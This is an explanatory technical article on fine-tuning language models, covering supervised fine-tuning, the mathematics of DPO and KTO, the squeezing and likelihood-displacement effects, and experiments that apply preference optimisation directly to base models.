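- The end token's score starts at zero and rises steadily, reaching 15 after 250 tokens.
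- Every token that has already appeared loses 1.5 points.
- Fifteen tokens have fixed scores. "I", "We" and "should" lose points because the base model used them in mistaken refusals, and characters from the chat template lose points because the model kept repeating them. Tokens for lists, headings and exclamation marks gain a point.

The end-token rule is written by hand, but it resembles the model Welleck and colleagues designed, in which the probability of stopping keeps rising. Ignoring the other rules, if the base model gives the end token a probability of 0.05%, the rule raises it to about 17% by the 100th token and 80% by the 150th. In practice, every response ended before 250 tokens.

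The paper defines the repetition rule over the response so far, but the printed code counts from the start of the user's turn. The rule therefore probably also penalises words from the request, which should discourage the model from copying the prompt.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the result with the same base model after SFT on LIMA. They used a language model to compare pairs of responses to the same requests and corrected for length, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

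| Rules applied to the base model | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| All three | 24.4% |
| All except the end-token rule | 10.4% |
| All except the repetition rule | 14.3% |
| All except the fixed scores | 16.3% |

Leaving out the end-token rule worsened the results most, but every rule contributed. None of the rules contains information about what a request is or how to answer one.

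Still, the adjusted model lost most of its comparisons, winning 24.4%, and its opponent had SFT on only about a thousand examples. The paper prints three of the adjusted model's responses, and the researchers consider only one, about how to play kickball, a really good answer. Asked how the US states got their names, the model described the country's size and its first European settlers. The researchers say they didn't pick these samples and that many others are more reasonable.

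They also tuned the rules by hand on a set of 56 requests and tested them on a single base model, with greedy decoding throughout. Some of the gain may come from fixing problems caused by the test's chat template, which was unfamiliar to the base model. Some of the fixed scores exist only to suppress pieces of that template. The 2.4% baseline is therefore unfavorable to the base model, which would probably do much better with a prompt like URIAL.

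### Telling format from ability

When a base model gives a bad response, it may be unable to do the task, or it may have written the wrong kind of text. Two changes that require no training help to tell which. The first is a stop string, which ends generation when a chosen piece of text appears, such as a new line that begins with "Question:". If the remaining text is correct, the model could do the task and only failed to stop. The second is a few-shot prompt, which contains worked examples that show the model what kind of text should come next. If neither change helps, inability is the more likely explanation, though poor examples could also be at fault.

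The bar-exam researchers used a script to remove the invented questions and keep the original answer, which had much the same effect as a stop string. In the *Self-Instruct* experiment, Wang and Kordi's team ran the GPT-3 models without stop strings. GPT-3 scored 6.8 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer that runs from 0 to 100, while an early InstructGPT scored 40.8. Rambling can lower these scores sharply because ROUGE-L penalises extra words heavily. A correct five-word answer followed by 145 words of rambling would score about 6.5. T5-LM, an untuned model with a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 25.7 on the same tasks, which also suggests that the scores reflect more than ability.

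GPT-3 did much better with examples. *Self-Instruct* gave it some of 175 hand-written tasks and had it generate new instructions, inputs and outputs in the same form. One of the researchers checked 200 of the results and judged 58% of the outputs correct and acceptable. Automatic filters removed outputs that repeated the input, among other things, and GPT-3 was then fine-tuned on the remaining text. Its score rose from 6.8 to 39.9, almost level with the early InstructGPT. No stronger model had supplied any of the answers, so most of the original failure must have been due to format.

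If SFT mainly corrects the format, it should help little on tasks that already look like ordinary text. Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on seven such tasks, which were written as unfinished sentences or paragraphs and involved commonsense reasoning or working out what a pronoun refers to. FLAN beat its base model on only three of them, but it improved substantially on most tasks that people would naturally phrase as instructions.

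A few-shot prompt is an imperfect test, because the examples may also teach the model something about the task. Hewitt and colleagues avoided this by measuring probabilities instead of generating text. They checked whether a model, given a request, assigned a higher probability to the proper response than to a good response to some other request. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time as a base model and 77.4% after SFT. For OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers hadn't deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. SFT had therefore not improved the models' ability to match responses to requests. But both responses can be extremely improbable, so a model can pass this test and still almost never write a good response.

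If that is the problem, making responses in general more probable should solve much of it. Hewitt and colleagues trained the two base models on LIMA's responses with the requests deleted. These models couldn't learn which response belongs to which request, yet they won about 43% of comparisons with models trained on the full data. Training on a single kind of task also helped. Llama-2-7B fine-tuned only on GSM8K's math problems won 23.7% of its comparisons, about as many as with the three rules. Training on chess games didn't help. The model won 2.1% of its comparisons, and almost all of its responses were more chess games.

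## Why does preference optimisation depend on the model it starts from?

Training on responses alone, as Hewitt and colleagues did, makes responses in general more probable. DPO doesn't guarantee this, because its loss depends only on how the model has changed relative to its reference. The loss can therefore become very low while good responses remain extremely improbable.

### From the objective to the loss

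DPO starts from the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward minus the KL penalty with its coefficient β. Rafailov and colleagues use a known formula for the best possible model under this objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, and ∝ again means rescaling the results to add up to 1. Lambert works through the proof, which rearranges the objective into −β times the KL divergence between π and π\*, plus a term that doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two models agree, so π\* maximises the objective.

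The best model therefore multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward. For the ratio of two responses *a* and *b*, the rescaling cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model gives an answer a log-probability 180 lower than that of an echo of the prompt, and β is 0.1. The answer becomes more likely than the echo only if its reward is more than 18 higher. DPO connects rewards to preferences through the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer *a* to *b* with probability σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). A reward difference of 18 means that people would choose the echo about once in 66 million comparisons, and no dataset could show a preference that strong. With β at 0.01, the threshold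 falls to 1.8, at which people would choose the answer 86% of the time.

To get a loss, Rafailov and colleagues solve the first formula for the reward and substitute the trained model for π\*. The rescaling cancels again, because both responses in a pair have the same prompt. For a chosen response *y*_w and a rejected response *y*_l, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

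The quantity *m* is the margin. The reference model contributes only one number per pair, the difference between its log-probabilities for the two responses. The loss does not depend on the absolute probability of either response or on responses outside the pair.

The gradient, which determines each update, is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\bigr]$$

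Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight of σ(−*m*), where *m* is the margin. If the model starts as a copy of the reference, the margin is zero and the weight is 0.5 for every pair, however improbable the responses are. At a margin of 4, the weight is 0.018, so pairs that the model has already separated have little effect. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

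If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a language model that fits them perfectly over all possible responses is provably the π\* for the underlying reward. But real datasets have only a few pairs per prompt, often just one, and many different language models have the same low loss on them. Which of these training produces depends on the model it starts from.

### The same loss from two starting points

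The following log-probabilities are invented, with β = 0.1. The echo appears in no training pair, and for simplicity it stays fixed.

| | Base model before DPO | Base model after DPO | SFT model before DPO | SFT model after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −200 | −180 | −90 | −70 |
| Rejected response | −180 | −200 | −85 | −105 |
| Echo of the prompt | −20 | −20 | −120 | −120 |
| Margin | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
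| Loss | 0.693 | 0.018 | 0.693 | 0.018 |

In both cases, the chosen response gains 20 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 20, so the margin is 0.1 × (20 + 20) = 4 and the loss is the same. But in the base model the echo is still about 10⁶⁹ times as likely as the chosen response, while in the SFT model it is far less likely. Further training on this pair would hardly help the base model, because the weight on the pair's gradient has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.018.

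The value of −90 after SFT is realistic for a short response. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) measured a rise from about −130 to −90 for chosen responses during SFT. But the example doesn't predict how often the model echoes. Even the base model's echo has a probability of only 2 × 10⁻⁹, and a long answer has an enormous number of equally good variants. The model's behaviour in practice depends on the total probability of good answers compared with that of everything else, and the loss doesn't measure either total.

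When there is no SFT model, Rafailov and colleagues address this problem by recommending that the base model first be trained on the preferred responses, to bring the reference closer to the model that wrote the pairs. They did this with the base model Pythia-2.8B, on a dataset of 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unknown model. In the example, this step replaces the base model's starting point with the SFT model's.

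SFT on chosen responses also changes the probability of text the model never trained on. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the probability of rejected responses and of paraphrases rose at first, then fell as SFT continued.

### How strong should the constraint be?

A smaller β lets the model move further from its reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*) varied β for two SFT models, built on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They trained both on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4. The first two columns of results are scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with its own, corrected so that longer responses have no advantage. The last column shows how often the Mistral model gave a higher probability to the better response in a held-out pair.

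| β | Mistral score | Llama 2 score | Better response more probable (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 70.4% |

At the common setting of 0.1, the Mistral model raised the probability of the better response relative to the worse one in 71.8% of held-out pairs, but gave the better response the higher probability in only 49.5%. DPO had moved most pairs in the right direction without reversing the starting model's order. Length may explain part of the 49.5% figure, since longer responses have lower probabilities.

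Lowering β reversed more pairs but eventually made the responses worse. Liu and colleagues found that a weak constraint produced extreme changes in the probabilities of some tokens, which they think makes the model unstable. The best β in their tests was 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other, and no theorem predicts the best value. A base model has further to move, which is a reason to use a smaller β, but it might also degenerate sooner. Experiments that skip SFT have tested this.

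The reference can be a model other than the starting one. Liu and colleagues also tried two more capable models as references and found that they helped only when compatible with the model being trained. The researchers think compatibility depends on similar architectures or pretraining data. The reference and the trained model didn't need to share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

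A better reference can do only so much for a base model, because the reference contributes just one number per pair to the loss. Using an instruct model as the reference would change how far apart the probabilities of the two responses need to be, but it wouldn't make either response more probable at the start of training. Removing the reference didn't help in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the reference-free objectives did no better than DPO with its best β.

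### The first few tokens

DPO treats every token in a response equally, although the first few largely determine what follows. Raising the log-probability of a chosen response by 20 has the same effect on the margin whether the gain comes from the first five tokens or the last hundred, but only a gain in the first five makes the model more likely to begin that response. This should matter most for base models, since base and chat models differed most at the start of a response in the Llama 2 comparison.

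Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested a correction called POET, which cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. They prove that comparing prefixes of equal length leads to the same optimal model as DPO. The proof assumes that the comparison includes the value of the best continuation from each prefix, which nobody knows in practice. They therefore kept the labels for the full responses and checked whether truncation changed which response was better. It did not in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the model and data.

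POET raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.9 to 24.7 for a Mistral model and from 16.9 to 28.4 for a Llama 3 model. The paper labels both models "Base", although they had already undergone SFT on 200,000 conversations. The gains were smaller for the official instruct models, from 65.9 to 70.4 for Llama 3 and from 78.4 to 79.7 for Gemma 2. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the Llama instruct model's score fell from 36.3 to 29.1.

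The gains were larger for the models with less post-training, which fits the idea that early tokens matter more in those models. But the difference could also come from the training data, because the Llama instruct model trained on pairs of its own responses, while the "Base" models trained on UltraFeedback.

### Where the probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so pushing a rejected response down must make something else more likely. Ren and Sutherland analysed where the probability goes, starting with a single token. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the simplest case, a step of size *h* that pushes down a token *y* changes the logits *z* as follows:

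$$z_y \to z_y - h(1-p_y), \qquad z_i \to z_i + h\,p_i \ \text{ for every other token } i$$

The logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most. Ren and Sutherland call the result the squeezing effect. The next table shows it for an invented three-token vocabulary and a deliberately large step, *h* = 2.

| Token | Before | After pushing down C | After pushing down A |
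|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.980 | 0.862 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.019 | 0.126 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

Lowering the probability of token C frees at most 0.01, but token A gains 0.08. Most of that gain comes from token B, which the update didn't target. Lowering A instead raises the probability of both other tokens. Untargeted tokens therefore lose more probability when the rejected response is already improbable.

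Off-policy pairs are more likely to have this problem because they contain more tokens to which the trained model assigns low probability. The model's own samples consist mostly of high-probability tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as an explanation of why on-policy DPO often works better. For a base model that rarely writes like an assistant, almost any pair of assistant responses is off-policy in this sense.

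Ren and Sutherland prove only part of this account. For logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural language model, they prove that one such step always lowers the probability of the rejected option and raises that of the most likely other option. They also describe a general trend for the effect to be stronger when the rejected option is improbable, which they support with simulations. The proof leaves out the push towards the chosen response. At the first token, both responses follow the same prompt, so this push and the push away from the rejected response cancel on every token except the chosen and rejected ones, and squeezing matters only after the responses diverge.

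Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During off-policy DPO, the chosen responses, rejected responses and paraphrases all eventually became less probable. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at every position in each chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. It measures how concentrated the model's predictions are on the top-ranked tokens, which needn't form a sensible text when put together.

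Response probabilities fell faster during DPO after ten passes of SFT than after one. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is because long SFT makes the model's predictions sharper and the rejected responses less probable. If so, a little SFT could reduce squeezing by making assistant responses more probable in general, while a lot of SFT could bring it back.

As a remedy, they included the rejected responses in SFT and then ran DPO as usual. They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B. Before DPO, their model won 47% of comparisons with a model trained with ordinary SFT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% when ChatGPT judged and 60% when Claude judged. Squeezing was also weaker, as the theory predicts.

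Later work has refined the explanation. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. According to its analysis, DPO often still gives these responses enough weight to keep lowering their probability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) derives squeezing from the curvature of the loss. In its theory, errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most, and penalising curvature during training reduces them.

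Removing the push against rejected responses would also avoid squeezing, but it could hurt generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured this push separately from the push towards preferred responses. The push against rejected responses had no clear benefit on data like the training data, but later in training it helped shape behaviour on other data. The paper suggests that this may be why DPO generalises better than SFT.

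### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The loss falls whenever the margin grows, even if the chosen response becomes less likely. In the invented SFT example, suppose the chosen response's log-probability falls from −90 to −100 and the rejected one's from −85 to −135. The margin is again 4 and the loss again 0.018. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement" and examine which responses become more likely instead.

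The first experiments used a single prompt and one-token responses. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of the same word, such as "yes". Probability shifted in a similar way in base models without SFT, so SFT, which earlier work had suggested as the cause, can't be the only one.

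The explanation is geometric. A model represents its current context as a vector, called a hidden state, and has another vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector and the hidden state. Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that the vector for "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 0) and "Yes" is (2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, (1, 1). A step of that size changes the logit of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", but the logit of its opposite, "Yes", increases the most.

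Razin and colleagues prove that displacement is worse when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, and that the tokens whose vectors align best with the difference between those two gain the most probability. The proofs cover training on a single pair with very small steps, and they assume that training can adjust hidden states freely. For longer responses, the similarity between the two responses' hidden states also matters.

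The researchers simplified this last result into a similarity measure, the CHES score. To test it, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback with different scores. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a more obvious measure of similarity, didn't predict displacement.

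Squeezing can also cause displacement. If B in the three-token table belonged to a chosen response, pushing down C would take away most of B's probability. Off-policy pairs therefore make displacement worse too, through squeezing. But Razin and colleagues' most harmful case used on-policy pairs. When they sampled responses to unsafe requests from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained the model to prefer refusals, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts in their datasets, both responses were refusals, so training often pushed down one refusal in favour of a similar one.

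Neither pairs whose responses came from a variety of other models nor the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores caused this drop. On-policy sampling therefore avoids very improbable rejected responses, but it can produce pairs whose responses are too similar. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO usually improves models. Lambert notes that its exact effect in practice isn't well known.

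### Does this explain repetition after DPO?

Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing could make a model repeat itself. As the most likely token at each step becomes more likely, the model has fewer chances to leave a loop. This fits the earlier arithmetic about loops, but their direct evidence is two sample responses. They say their modified SFT made such responses less common but give no counts, and their win rates exclude degenerate responses.

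*TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogue models for autism therapy, also found much more repetition after DPO, along with longer responses, on a test of whether models flatter or give in to the user. Its own variant of DPO avoided this. The result confirms that DPO can increase repetition, but it doesn't show that squeezing caused the increase.

DPO can also reduce repetition. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) used training pairs in which the chosen response was correct and the rejected one contained text repeated 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. Training on these pairs greatly reduced repetition in all three kinds of failure the researchers studied.

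*One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model converted to process text as bytes. DPO alone reduced the share of responses that repeated, stuttered or hit the length limit from 11.9% to 7.7%. A fine-tuning stage that the paper calls RFT, followed by two rounds of DPO, reduced it to 0.2%. But the score on 300 GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7% with DPO alone, and to 92.7% when RFT came first.

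So DPO doesn't always increase repetition, and its effect probably depends heavily on which responses the preference pairs reject. If the rejected responses contain loops, each update directly makes loops less likely. If no pair contains a loop, nothing in the loss discourages loops, and squeezing can make the model's existing tendencies stronger. For a base model, these may include echoing the prompt or adding another question to a list.

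## What happened when preference optimisation was run without supervised fine-tuning?

A low DPO loss doesn't guarantee that good responses become likely, but only experiments can show how much this matters. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups applied preference methods directly to base models. Some of the models could hardly hold a conversation, while others did about as well as models trained with an SFT stage. The outcome depended on the method, the task and how the researchers measured success.

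### DPO straight on Mistral-7B

In 2023, Hugging Face built a chat model called Zephyr from the base model Mistral-7B. It trained the model with SFT on UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5, and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) also trained the base model with DPO alone to find out whether both stages were necessary.

They used two benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench scores a model's answers in two-turn conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. The original version of AlpacaEval measures how often a model's response beats an older OpenAI model's. Each stage in the table is one pass through its data.

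| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred responses | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |

Tunstall and colleagues concluded that models can't learn from feedback at all without SFT. The table doesn't fully support that, because it has no row for the base Mistral-7B model. DPO may have improved the base model a lot and still left it far behind the models that had SFT. The DPO-only model also wasn't trained on the 200,000 UltraChat conversations used for SFT, so it had less training data as well as one fewer training stage.

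In a sample response to a question about a runner who overtakes the second person in a race, the DPO-only model gave the same two sentences as the model trained with both stages. It then repeated the chat template's markers for the system, user and assistant turns over and over. A stop string would have left a good answer, which suggests that the score of 4.76 partly reflects a failure to stop. The DPO-only model also got the follow-up question wrong, answering that overtaking the last person puts the runner in last place.

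### KTO and the claim that SFT is optional

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) needs only a label of good or bad for each response, not a pair. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based its loss on a model of how people value gains and losses. Let *r* be the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference model. The value of a response is then

$$v = \begin{cases} \sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the response is good} \\ \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if the response is bad} \end{cases}$$

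With the default weights, the loss is the average of 1 − *v*. The threshold *z*₀ estimates the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference. The program computes it by matching responses with the wrong prompts and averaging their changes in log-probability. If the model simply makes every response more likely, *z*₀ rises along with *r* and the loss hardly falls.

KTO's loss can be lower when the good response becomes more likely than when it becomes less likely, even if DPO's loss is the same in both cases. Suppose β is 0.1 and *z*₀ is zero. In one case, the good response gains 10 in log-probability and the bad one loses 30. In another, the good response loses 10 and the bad one loses 50. DPO's margin is 4 and its loss 0.018 both times. KTO's loss for the two responses together starts at 1 and falls to 0.32 in the first case, but only to 0.74 in the second.

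That still isn't a reason to expect KTO to work on a base model, because KTO, like DPO, measures only changes from the reference model. If the log-probability of a good response rises from −200 to −160, its value is 0.98, which leaves little to gain from further training. This is true even if the model is still far more likely to echo the prompt, with a log-probability of −20.

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia base models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama base models with 7, 13 and 30 billion, using three public datasets of human feedback. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's response with the response that SFT would have used as its target. KTO alone beat DPO alone for all three Llama models, and the gap was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. KTO was also the only method they tested that did about as well alone as it did after SFT, which it achieved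 at 13 and 30 billion parameters.

KTO and DPO didn't differ significantly on the Pythia models. The researchers suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity before the difference appears. Capacity must mean more than parameter count here, because the largest Pythia model has more parameters than the smallest Llama model.

Without SFT, DPO made responses much longer, and the models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO kept the average length about the same. The researchers suggest this may explain KTO's success.

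DPO models may ramble partly because both responses in a pair finish with an end token. SFT raises the probability of stopping after every response, while DPO raises it after the chosen response and lowers it after the rejected one. But KTO does the same as DPO when its good and bad responses come from pairs, so this can't explain the difference between the two methods. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may have contributed to that difference. Most of these experiments used DPO's usual rate for every method, but the best rate for KTO turned out to be 2 to 10 times higher. The KTO models' responses may have stayed about the same length partly because training had changed the models less.

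Ethayarajh and colleagues also compared how the methods handle contradictory feedback in theory. Suppose 60% of people prefer response *a* to *b*, 40% prefer *b*, and β is 0.1. They show that the model that minimises DPO's loss still favours *b* if the reference model gives *b* more than (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times the probability of *a*. Gaps of that size between whole responses are common, and a poor reference model is more likely to favour the less preferred response. A KTO update, by contrast, makes *a* more likely relative to *b*. However, this compares the direction of one KTO update with the end result of DPO, so it doesn't prove that a model fully trained with KTO would favour *a*.

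After KTO on UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B, a newer base model, scored 11.25 on AlpacaEval 2 without SFT and 10.59 with it. On GSM8K, with eight worked examples in each prompt, it scored 57.92 without SFT and 60.20 with it.

The other result conflicts with Zephyr's. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and ranked by volunteers, and mention no SFT stage. The DPO model's responses won 60.0% (±3.7 points) of comparisons with the SFT targets, and the KTO model's won 65.2% (±3.6 points). Mistral's official instruct model won 62.1%. On this test, applying DPO directly to Mistral-7B produced a model about as good as the official one.

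### Four methods on the same base model

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) nearly repeated the Zephyr ablation in *Insights into Alignment*. They used the same base model, preference data and β of 0.1, and made one pass through the data, but they tested four methods: DPO, KTO, IPO (which trains towards a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one) and CPO (which drops the reference model).

On MT-Bench, DPO and IPO without SFT scored below the model trained with SFT alone, while KTO and CPO scored about the same as it. The CPO result is weak evidence about skipping SFT, because CPO's loss adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to a preference term, so a base model trained with CPO also gets SFT on about 60,000 responses. KTO's result is more informative because its loss has no SFT term.

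The academic benchmarks showed a different pattern. The next table gives scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Method | GSM8K from base | GSM8K after SFT | MMLU from base | MMLU after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.01 | 30.62 | 63.14 | 59.88 |
| IPO | 19.86 | 31.31 | 62.44 | 59.87 |
| KTO | 42.15 | 34.72 | 62.31 | 59.53 |
| CPO | 34.19 | 27.89 | 62.61 | 59.14 |

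The model with SFT alone scored 26.76 and 60.92. The DPO model did worse than the SFT model in conversation but nine points better in mathematics. Every method except IPO scored higher on both benchmarks when the researchers skipped SFT.

The prompts probably account for much of this. Both benchmarks put five worked examples before each question, which helps a base model with the format. The scoring also ignores most of what makes a chatbot pleasant to use. As in the Zephyr study, the table has no row for the base model before any post-training. Mistral-7B may already have had these scores, in which case the table mainly shows that SFT on UltraChat lowered them.

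### A thousand runs on a fixed budget

The most thorough study so far is *Balancing the Budget* by Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025). They studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference data. They ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with smaller models from both families as a check. The budgets went up to 20,000 examples, with 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% allocated to SFT.

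Each run trained and tested a single skill:

- For summarisation, the models condensed Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared the results with reference summaries.
- For helpfulness, GPT-4o compared answers to everyday requests with reference answers.
- For instruction following, the models took IFEval, a test with requirements that a program can check.
- For mathematics, they took GSM8K, with no worked examples in the prompt.

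With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. With more, a mixture of SFT and preference data worked better, and the best mixtures were mostly preference data. On all of the four tasks except instruction following, 5,000 examples with 25% used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with 75% used for SFT. In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

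These comparisons assume that an SFT example and a preference pair cost the same. For the mathematics data, the researchers paid GPT-4o about $0.0023 per SFT response and $0.0011 per preference judgement. They cite estimates for human work of $0.50 to $1 for a written response and $0.67 for a judgement. When they varied the price ratio from 10:1 to 1:5, SFT was worth a large share of the budget only if the budget was small or a written response cost much less than a judgement. Otherwise, it was better to do some SFT and spend the rest on preference data.

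Applying DPO directly to the base model, without SFT, did little or nothing for the smaller models on any task. The larger models improved at summarisation and instruction following once there was enough data, but only modestly at mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem.

To see how much SFT would fix the problem, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on a total of 10,000 examples, using 1,000, 100 or none of them for SFT and the rest for either DPO or KTO. With both methods, a small amount of SFT greatly improved performance in mathematics, while instruction following improved more gradually. The researchers reported that using under 10% of the examples for SFT raised performance on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

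### Reading fifty answers

The training data for mathematics used a strict format. Each line began with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, except the final line, which contained only the answer after a row of hash signs. The prompt also described this format. Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the models' responses to GSM8K questions and checked whether each had the correct answer, any step-by-step reasoning, and exactly the right format.

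The base model often replied with a single word or phrase and no reasoning. After DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, it reasoned in steps more often, but it didn't learn the exact format and its answers were hardly more accurate. After training on 1,000 SFT examples and 9,000 preference pairs instead, it mostly reasoned in steps and used the exact format. The average length of 50 responses changed similarly.

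| Model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|
| Base model | 289 |
| DPO on 10,000 pairs | 568 |
| SFT on 1,000 examples | 426 |
| SFT on 1,000 examples, then DPO on 9,000 pairs | 446 |
| Training data | 457 |

Responses from the model trained with DPO alone were about a quarter longer than those in the training data. In one example, the models had to find the price of a pair of boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels combined, one at $33 and the other at twice that. The base model answered $200. The DPO-only model numbered its lines, set up an equation it didn't solve, and then wrote a line about "38 + 0" five times. The SFT model used the right format and added up the heels correctly, but it subtracted the $5 instead of adding it and got $94. Only the model trained with both SFT and DPO got the correct answer, $104. In this example, SFT supplied the form of the solution and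 DPO may have corrected the reasoning, though one question can't establish that.

The way the researchers made the pairs may explain why DPO alone didn't teach the format. They sampled the responses from a copy of Llama 3.1 8B already trained with SFT on 1,000 formatted solutions, so both responses in most pairs probably open with "Step 1:". DPO raises the probability of that opening for the chosen response and lowers it by the same amount for the rejected one, so the changes cancel. The model learns only from the point where the responses first differ. SFT, by contrast, raises the probability of every token in an example, including those that all good and bad solutions share.

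The choice of model to generate the pairs gave the mixed recipe an advantage. A Llama model trained on 1,000 SFT examples closely resembles the model that generated the pairs, so the pairs were nearly on-policy for it. They were off-policy for the base model, and the squeezing effect (probability moving from unlikely tokens to the most likely one) could do more harm there. Pairs sampled from the base model might have suited it better, but they would have contained fewer good solutions. The researchers chose the model that generated the pairs partly because it had some mathematical ability.

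Their own explanation is that DPO penalises step-by-step reasoning because it is far from what the base model usually writes. If so, a smaller β should help, because it constrains the model less tightly to the base model. They tried this with 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, and lower values improved the mathematics scores only slightly. The strong constraint is therefore at most part of the problem. This fits the cancellation argument, because shared tokens get no signal whatever the value of β.

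These results come only from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. The researchers also used data for one skill at a time, so the study doesn't show what DPO alone would do with a broad mixture of conversations.

### Starting from a full instruct model

Many papers on preference methods compare two other starting points, a base model after light SFT and an official instruct model. They often label the first "Base", so readers can easily mistake these experiments for tests of skipping SFT. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a range of methods from both starting points, using only UltraChat for the light SFT. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, against a 2023 version of GPT-4. SimPO, in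 the last row, drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length.

| Training | Llama-3-8B after light SFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 9.92 | 37.57 |
| DPO | 38.54 | 53.98 |
| IPO | 34.56 | 50.50 |
| CPO | 36.04 | 52.07 |
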